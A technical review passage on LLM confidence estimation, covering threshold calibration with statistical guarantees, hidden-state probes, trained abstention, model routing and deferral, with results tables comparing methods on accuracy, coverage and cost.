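If the method tries several thresholds, it divides *δ* among them, so each has to pass a stricter test. Geifman and El-Yaniv limit the number of tests by repeatedly halving the range of thresholds, so 5,000 examples require only 13. In one experiment, they used about 5,000 labelled images to set an image classifier's threshold for an error rate of at most 2% with 99.9% confidence. The classifier answered on 85% of new images and got 1.5% of those wrong.

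*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a general method. For each threshold, the method tests the hypothesis that the true error rate is too high, and accepts the threshold only if the test rejects that hypothesis. In the example with 50 cases, a probe with a true error rate of exactly 10% would make five or fewer errors 62% of the time, so the test would not reject the hypothesis. If no threshold passes, the method returns none.

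Their *fixed sequence testing* avoids dividing *δ* among the thresholds. The operator chooses an order in advance, usually from strict to lenient, and tests each threshold at the full *δ* until one fails. The last threshold to pass is safe to use. The first threshold should not be so strict that it leaves too few cases to pass the test. For a 10% error target and *δ* = 10%, a threshold with no errors still needs at least 22 cases to pass, since 0.9²² is just under 0.1.

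Dividing *δ* among ten thresholds raises the minimum to 44 cases, because 0.9⁴⁴ is just under 0.01. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives the same figure, along with minimums of 29 cases for a 15% error rate, 21 for 20% and 13 for 30%. A probe that commits on 15% of prompts would need about 300 validation prompts to produce 44 committed forecasts, and all 44 would have to be right. With 500 committed forecasts, it could make at most 34 errors, so it would need a measured accuracy of at least 93.2% to guarantee 90%.

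Researchers have also tried to extend conformal methods to selective accuracy. *Conformal risk control* can bound quantities other than how often a set misses the truth, but its standard version requires a loss that only rises or only falls as the threshold increases. The ten questions show why selective risk doesn't meet this requirement. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) therefore gives only an approximate guarantee, which becomes more accurate as the number of calibration examples grows.

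*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines LEC, an earlier method close to Ashok and May's rule. For a 10% error target, each accepted correct answer adds −0.1 to a total and each accepted wrong answer adds 0.9. Ashok and May's rule amounts to requiring a total of 0 or less, while LEC requires −1 or less. Wang and colleagues construct a case in which LEC's stricter requirement still misses the target. This can also happen with the probe that is always 85% accurate, because its ten most confident validation forecasts have about a 20% chance of all being correct, which is enough to bring the total to −1.

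Their remedy starts from a strict threshold that separate data have shown to be safe, then loosens it to admit a limited number of additional calibration examples. The limit depends on the strict threshold's margin, which is its coverage multiplied by the gap between the target error rate and its own error rate. With a 10% target, a threshold with 50% coverage and 4% errors has a margin of 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.04), or 0.03. If the margin is known and there are 1,000 calibration examples, their formula allows the threshold to admit at most 33 more, or about 3 percentage points of coverage.

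The resulting guarantee is also weaker than that of *Learn then Test*, because it holds only on average over the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. The risk at one operator's threshold can exceed the target if the risk at other operators' thresholds falls below it. *Learn then Test* limits the probability that the risk at the chosen threshold exceeds the target. Both methods require calibration examples that represent the prompts the system will later receive.

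## How well selective answering and deferral work in practice

A forecast is useful if a system that acts on it does better than one with a simpler policy, such as always answering, always using the same larger model, or passing on questions at random. When a system passes some questions to a person, a search tool or another model, its accuracy changes by

*D* × (*r* − *m*)

Here *D* is the share of questions deferred, *r* is the recipient's accuracy on those questions, and *m* is the accuracy the model would have had on them. A good forecast of the model's errors lowers *m* but does not raise *r*.

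### A confidence score that needs no training

Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, describe a score called *Internal Confidence*, which requires no labelled examples. It has three steps:

1. Put the question in a prompt that asks the model whether it can answer accurately, "Yes" or "No".
2. Take the hidden states at every layer for the last few tokens. Convert each one into word scores as if it came from the top layer, and compute the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".
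3. Average these probabilities over layers and then over tokens, giving most weight to the last layer and the last token.

The weight *d* layers or tokens from the end is proportional to exp(−*d*²), so the last layer gets 72% of the weight, the one before it 27%, and the one before that 1%. For Llama 3.1 8B, this slight averaging gave an average AUROC of 0.64 over three datasets, compared with 0.56 for the last layer and token alone. It made no difference for the smaller Phi-3.

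Chen and colleagues also used Qwen2.5 14B to compare the score with methods that need the model to answer first. The first three columns of numbers are AUROCs.

| Method | TriviaQA | SciQ (science) | GSM8K | Seconds per GSM8K question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Confidence | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.3 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 25.1 |
| Model's judgement of its own answer | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 22.3 |
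| Agreement between repeated samples | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 151.8 |

Internal Confidence did better than the model's judgement of its own answer on all three datasets, but worse than the answer's probability. The paper's text describes Internal Confidence as the best method on GSM8K, but in the paper's results the answer's probability performed best there.

The difference in speed is also less useful than it seems, because most of those 25 seconds are spent writing an answer that the system often needs anyway. If a forecast takes 0.3 seconds, an answer takes 25 seconds, and the system passes on 30% of questions, then forecasting first takes an average of 0.3 + 0.7 × 25 = 17.8 seconds per question. That saves 29% of the small model's time compared with answering first.

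In two further tests, Phi-3 answered TriviaQA questions itself when Internal Confidence was high. Otherwise it received web search results in one test and passed the question to Llama 3.1 8B in the other. Chen and colleagues report that some thresholds reduced searches or handovers without lowering accuracy, but they show the results only as curves, without numbers for accuracy or the share of questions deferred. They compare the system only with always or never using search or Llama, not with other ways of choosing which questions to defer. The plain probability of "Yes" would likely have worked as well, since it and Internal Confidence both had an AUROC of 0.65 for Phi-3 on TriviaQA.

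### Choosing a model from hidden states

*Routing* means choosing which of several models should answer each question. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of five options: two 7-billion-parameter models, and GPT-OSS 20B with low, medium and high reasoning effort. Their router picks the option with the highest value of

*p* − *λc*

where *p* is the forecast probability of a right answer, *c* is the option's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and *λ* sets how much cost matters. The results on 5,000 competition mathematics problems were as follows. Each option answered by majority vote over five samples.

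| Strategy | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 82.7% | $3.28 |
| Always GPT-OSS, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| Always GPT-OSS, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Random choice | 88.9% | $15.43 |
| Router, *λ* = 0.2 | 91.7% | $10.35 |
| Router, *λ* = 0 | 93.0% | $28.37 |
| Perfect choice | 95.7% | $6.37 |

The paper's main result is that the router matches high effort at 70% lower cost. But always choosing medium effort would save about as much and lose only 0.6 points of accuracy. Compared with that policy, the router with *λ* = 0.2 cost 12% less and was 0.3 points more accurate, though the accuracy difference could be due to chance.

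Lugoloobi and colleagues also replaced the probes with agreement between samples. On the same problems, this scored 92.4% but cost $77.88, because all five options had to answer every problem before the system could choose one. A probe router that scored 92.1% cost $12.56 and sent only 1% of problems to high effort. On GSM8K, agreement scored 95.8% and a probe router scored 94.5%, but agreement cost about 11 times as much. The probe router had no benefit there over always using Qwen2.5-Math, which also scored 94.5% and cost slightly less.

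In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) used the hidden states of open models to predict which other models, including closed ones, would answer correctly. They compared their router with several that use only the question's text, across three pools of models. The text router shown in this table is the most accurate of those in each pool.

| Pool | Best single model | Text router | Hidden-state router | Perfect choice |
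|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 large models | 65.4% | 73.7% | 76.3% | 89.3% |
| 20 small models | 71.2% | 74.0% | 75.4% | 92.0% |
| 9 models of mixed size | 82.2% | 83.3% | 83.4% | 89.4% |

In the pool of large models, the hidden-state router cost 74% less than the most expensive model and the text router cost 70% less, so most of the benefit came from routing itself rather than from using hidden states. In the mixed pool, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, hidden states predicted correctness much better than text did (average AUROC 0.88 versus 0.81), but the final accuracy was almost the same. All nine models were right on 52.5% of those questions and all were wrong on 12.8%, so the choice of model could affect accuracy on only about a third. The hidden-state router saved more money in this pool, 29% versus 16% for the text router.

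These gains don't depend on a model having special knowledge of itself. The states of Qwen3.5 122B predicted GPT-OSS 120B's correctness in the mixed pool with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for GPT-OSS's own states. The advantage of hidden states over text may also partly reflect size, because the states came from models with 20 to 122 billion parameters, far more than the Qwen and DeBERTa models used by some text routers. But a smaller model may be enough. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) reports that simple classifiers on one hidden state from Qwen2.5 7B can compete with more complex routers.

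### Selective answering and models trained to abstain

A developer can train a model to abstain instead of putting a threshold on a score. The two approaches are hard to compare because a model can lower its error rate just by answering less often. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets each threshold so that both systems answer the same share of questions.

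The paper that introduced TAPS compared it with three ways of training a model to abstain. R-Tuning teaches a model to say whether it is sure of its answer. TruthRL gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. UCPO is similar but adjusts the reward for abstaining as training proceeds. TAPS trains the model only to answer accurately, then withholds its least confident answers. The following error rates are averages over three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions.

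| Trained method | Coverage | Its error rate | Original model, sample agreement | Original model, probe | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 42.7% | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 55.8% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 41.4% | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

A threshold on the original model's answers beat two of the three trained methods, but not TruthRL. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues split the error rate among answered questions into parts:

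error rate = *E*/*c* − *A* − *W*(1 − *c*)/*c*

*E* is the original model's error rate when it answers everything, and *c* is the coverage. *A* is the net number of wrong answers that training turned into right ones, divided by the number of questions answered. *W* is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, coverage was 72.7% and *E* was about 39.8%. The error rates were

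TruthRL: 0.547 − 0.061 − 0.376 × 0.862 = 16.2%

Sample agreement: 0.547 − 0 − 0.376 × 0.868 = 22.1%

TruthRL was no better at choosing which questions to leave unanswered, so its whole advantage came from answering more questions correctly. The averages are consistent with this, with *W* at 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for sample agreement. *W* was lower when the model judged its own answer (74.8%) and when the system used the probabilities of the answer's tokens (59.5%).

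This explains why TAPS does well, since it adds the better answers that TruthRL gets from training. Its average lead over TruthRL was small, however, and came from one model, Qwen3 8B. TAPS with a probe was slightly worse on the other two. The probe read the hidden state at the end of the answer, so these results support selective answering in general but provide little evidence about forecasts from the prompt.

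TAPS has a clearer advantage in control. An operator can move its threshold at any time, whereas changing how often TruthRL answers means training another model, and even that has little effect. Across abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine cases. Adding a separate threshold can make a TruthRL model answer less often but not more often, because the model wrote no answer to the questions it abstained on.

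### Right answers lost to abstaining

Over-abstention is easy to miss when a paper reports only how many errors its method avoids. *When to Speak, When to Abstain* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested several methods that need no training. For three-quarters of the questions, the model had learned the fact or was given a passage containing it. For the remaining quarter, neither was true.

Their method, *contrastive decoding with abstention*, runs the model on three prompts: the question alone, the question with the passage, and a version that tells the model to abstain if necessary. It mixes the three sets of next-word scores, giving the abstaining version more weight when the model seems uncertain with the other two. The results for Llama 3 8B on questions from Google searches were:

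| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt with the passage | 50.0% | 49.8% | 0.3% |
| Prompt that tells the model to abstain if necessary | 38.4% | 42.7% | 18.9% |
| Model checks its own answer | 35.1% | 46.3% | 18.6% |
| Threshold on the model's uncertainty | 45.2% | 39.1% | 15.8% |
| Contrastive decoding without abstention | 62.4% | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| Contrastive decoding with abstention | 52.3% | 32.5% | 15.2% |

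Kim and colleagues' method made the fewest errors. But compared with a similar method that almost never abstains, it reduced right answers by 10.1 percentage points and wrong answers by 5.0. If a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns none, this tradeoff is worthwhile only when a wrong answer loses more than about two points. Telling the model to check its own answer was worse, reducing right answers by 14.9 percentage points and wrong answers by only 3.5.

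### New questions and new models

A router can also fail on questions unlike those it was trained on. Varshney and colleagues trained theirs on science and technical exam questions and tested it on the humanities and social sciences. Accuracy was 88.2%, only 0.7 points lower than when the training data covered all subjects. But when they excluded Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, from the training data, accuracy on that test fell from 44.3% to 32.9%, and the AUROC was only 0.64. One of the text routers also scored 32.9%, so using hidden states gave no advantage over it in final accuracy.

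The probes that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained sometimes failed to transfer even between sets of math problems. For GPT-OSS at medium reasoning effort, a probe trained on competition problems ranked new competition problems with an AUROC of 0.85, while a probe trained on GSM8K scored only 0.54 on the same problems. Success was also harder to predict at higher reasoning effort, with the average AUROC over three datasets falling from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. This is a problem for routing, where predictions matter most for the option that uses the most compute.

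How well a probe works can also depend on the type of input. *ReLope* (2026) describes a probe that decides when a small model for text and images should pass a question to a larger one. The probe worked better when captions replaced the images, but this also changed which questions the small model answered correctly.

Updating a model can change what its confidence scores mean. After TAPS trained models for accuracy, the confidence signals that need no labels often became less reliable, especially in Llama 3.1 8B. Probes remained more reliable, but Zhang and colleagues had refitted them to each new version, so the results support refitting after every update and don't show how badly an old probe would perform. Refitting need not take many labelled questions, since the direction in *No Answer Needed* required few.

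Internal Confidence and any probe that reads the answering model's own states need access that closed models don't give. Varshney and colleagues avoid this by reading the states of a different model, which added less than 1% to the cost of their pool of large models. They still need the closed model's answers to many labelled questions, and they need new answers whenever its developer changes the model.

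### A probe that decides when to ask a teacher

Finding likely errors does not guarantee that help will fix them. In *What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026), a student model paused while solving a mathematics problem and wrote several possible questions for a teacher model. A probe used the student's hidden states before and after each question to predict how often the student would reach the right answer. If the lowest prediction was 0.6 or less, the student sent the question with the highest prediction, then rewrote the step using the teacher's reply.

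The probe's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.157 for a student with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.121 for one with 14 billion. This is a difference between model sizes, not an improvement from asking questions. Part of it may reflect the larger model's higher accuracy. On right-or-wrong outcomes, always forecasting 80% for a model that is right 80% of the time gives a Brier score of 0.16, and always forecasting 90% for one that is right 90% of the time gives 0.09.

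In most tests, the teacher was another copy of the student. The most selective version combined the probe with a separate model that grades reasoning steps. It triggered help in 14% of 3,839 cases, and the student's original answer was wrong in 51% of the cases that received help. Yet help raised accuracy on these cases by only 0.2 percentage points, or 0.03 points over all cases. Help raised accuracy by 19.3 points where the student had been wrong in all five attempts but lowered it by 13.8 points where the student had been right in all five, and the second kind of case was far more common.

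Without the grading model, the probe triggered requests for help in 29% of cases. Only 30% of those cases were errors, and accuracy on those cases fell by 1.3 points. In the selective version, the 14-billion-parameter student generated only 17% more text on 485 competition problems, and its accuracy rose from 88.5% to 89.1%, a change well within the margin of error.

When the 14-billion-parameter model taught the smallest one, asking for help at fixed intervals produced worse results than having the small model teach itself. Asking selectively worked slightly better with the stronger teacher, so Luo and colleagues suggest that the timing of help matters.

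### Passing questions to someone who is no better

A recipient can be more accurate than the model overall but no better on the questions it receives. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and a human expert would answer 800 correctly. A probe picks out the 300 questions the model is most likely to get wrong. The model would get only 120 of these right, so the probe is working well. But many of these questions are obscure, and the expert would also get only 120 right.

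| Policy | Right answers from the model | Right answers from the expert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers everything | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Defer the 300 questions the probe picks | 580 | 120 | 700 |
| Defer 300 questions at random | 490 | 240 | 730 |
| Expert answers everything | 0 | 800 | 800 |

The system gains nothing from consulting the expert on 300 questions. Deferring at random would work better, because the expert is on average 10 points more accurate than the model. An operator who assumed that the expert's overall accuracy of 80% would hold for the deferred questions would wrongly expect 240 right answers from the expert and 820 in total.

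The probe also fails to defer the questions that would have been most worth deferring. Of the 700 questions it doesn't defer, the model gets 120 wrong, while the expert would get only 20 wrong. The expert could therefore have corrected at least 100 of the model's errors.

Models are likely to share weaknesses, since the small models that Ashuach and colleagues compared were usually right or wrong on the same factual questions. A system that uses only the first model's score, as in the test that passed questions from Phi-3 to Llama, cannot account for the chance that the second model will fail on the same questions.

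*Learning to defer* addresses the problem by also estimating how well the recipient would do. The system defers only if the recipient's chance of being right exceeds the model's by enough to justify the cost. If neither is likely to be right, it should abstain. The routers described above do this kind of estimation when the recipient is another model, with a separate forecast for each one. None of these experiments deferred questions to people, whose answers are more expensive to collect as training data. An operator could start by giving an expert random samples of deferred and retained questions and comparing the expert's accuracy with the model's on each group.
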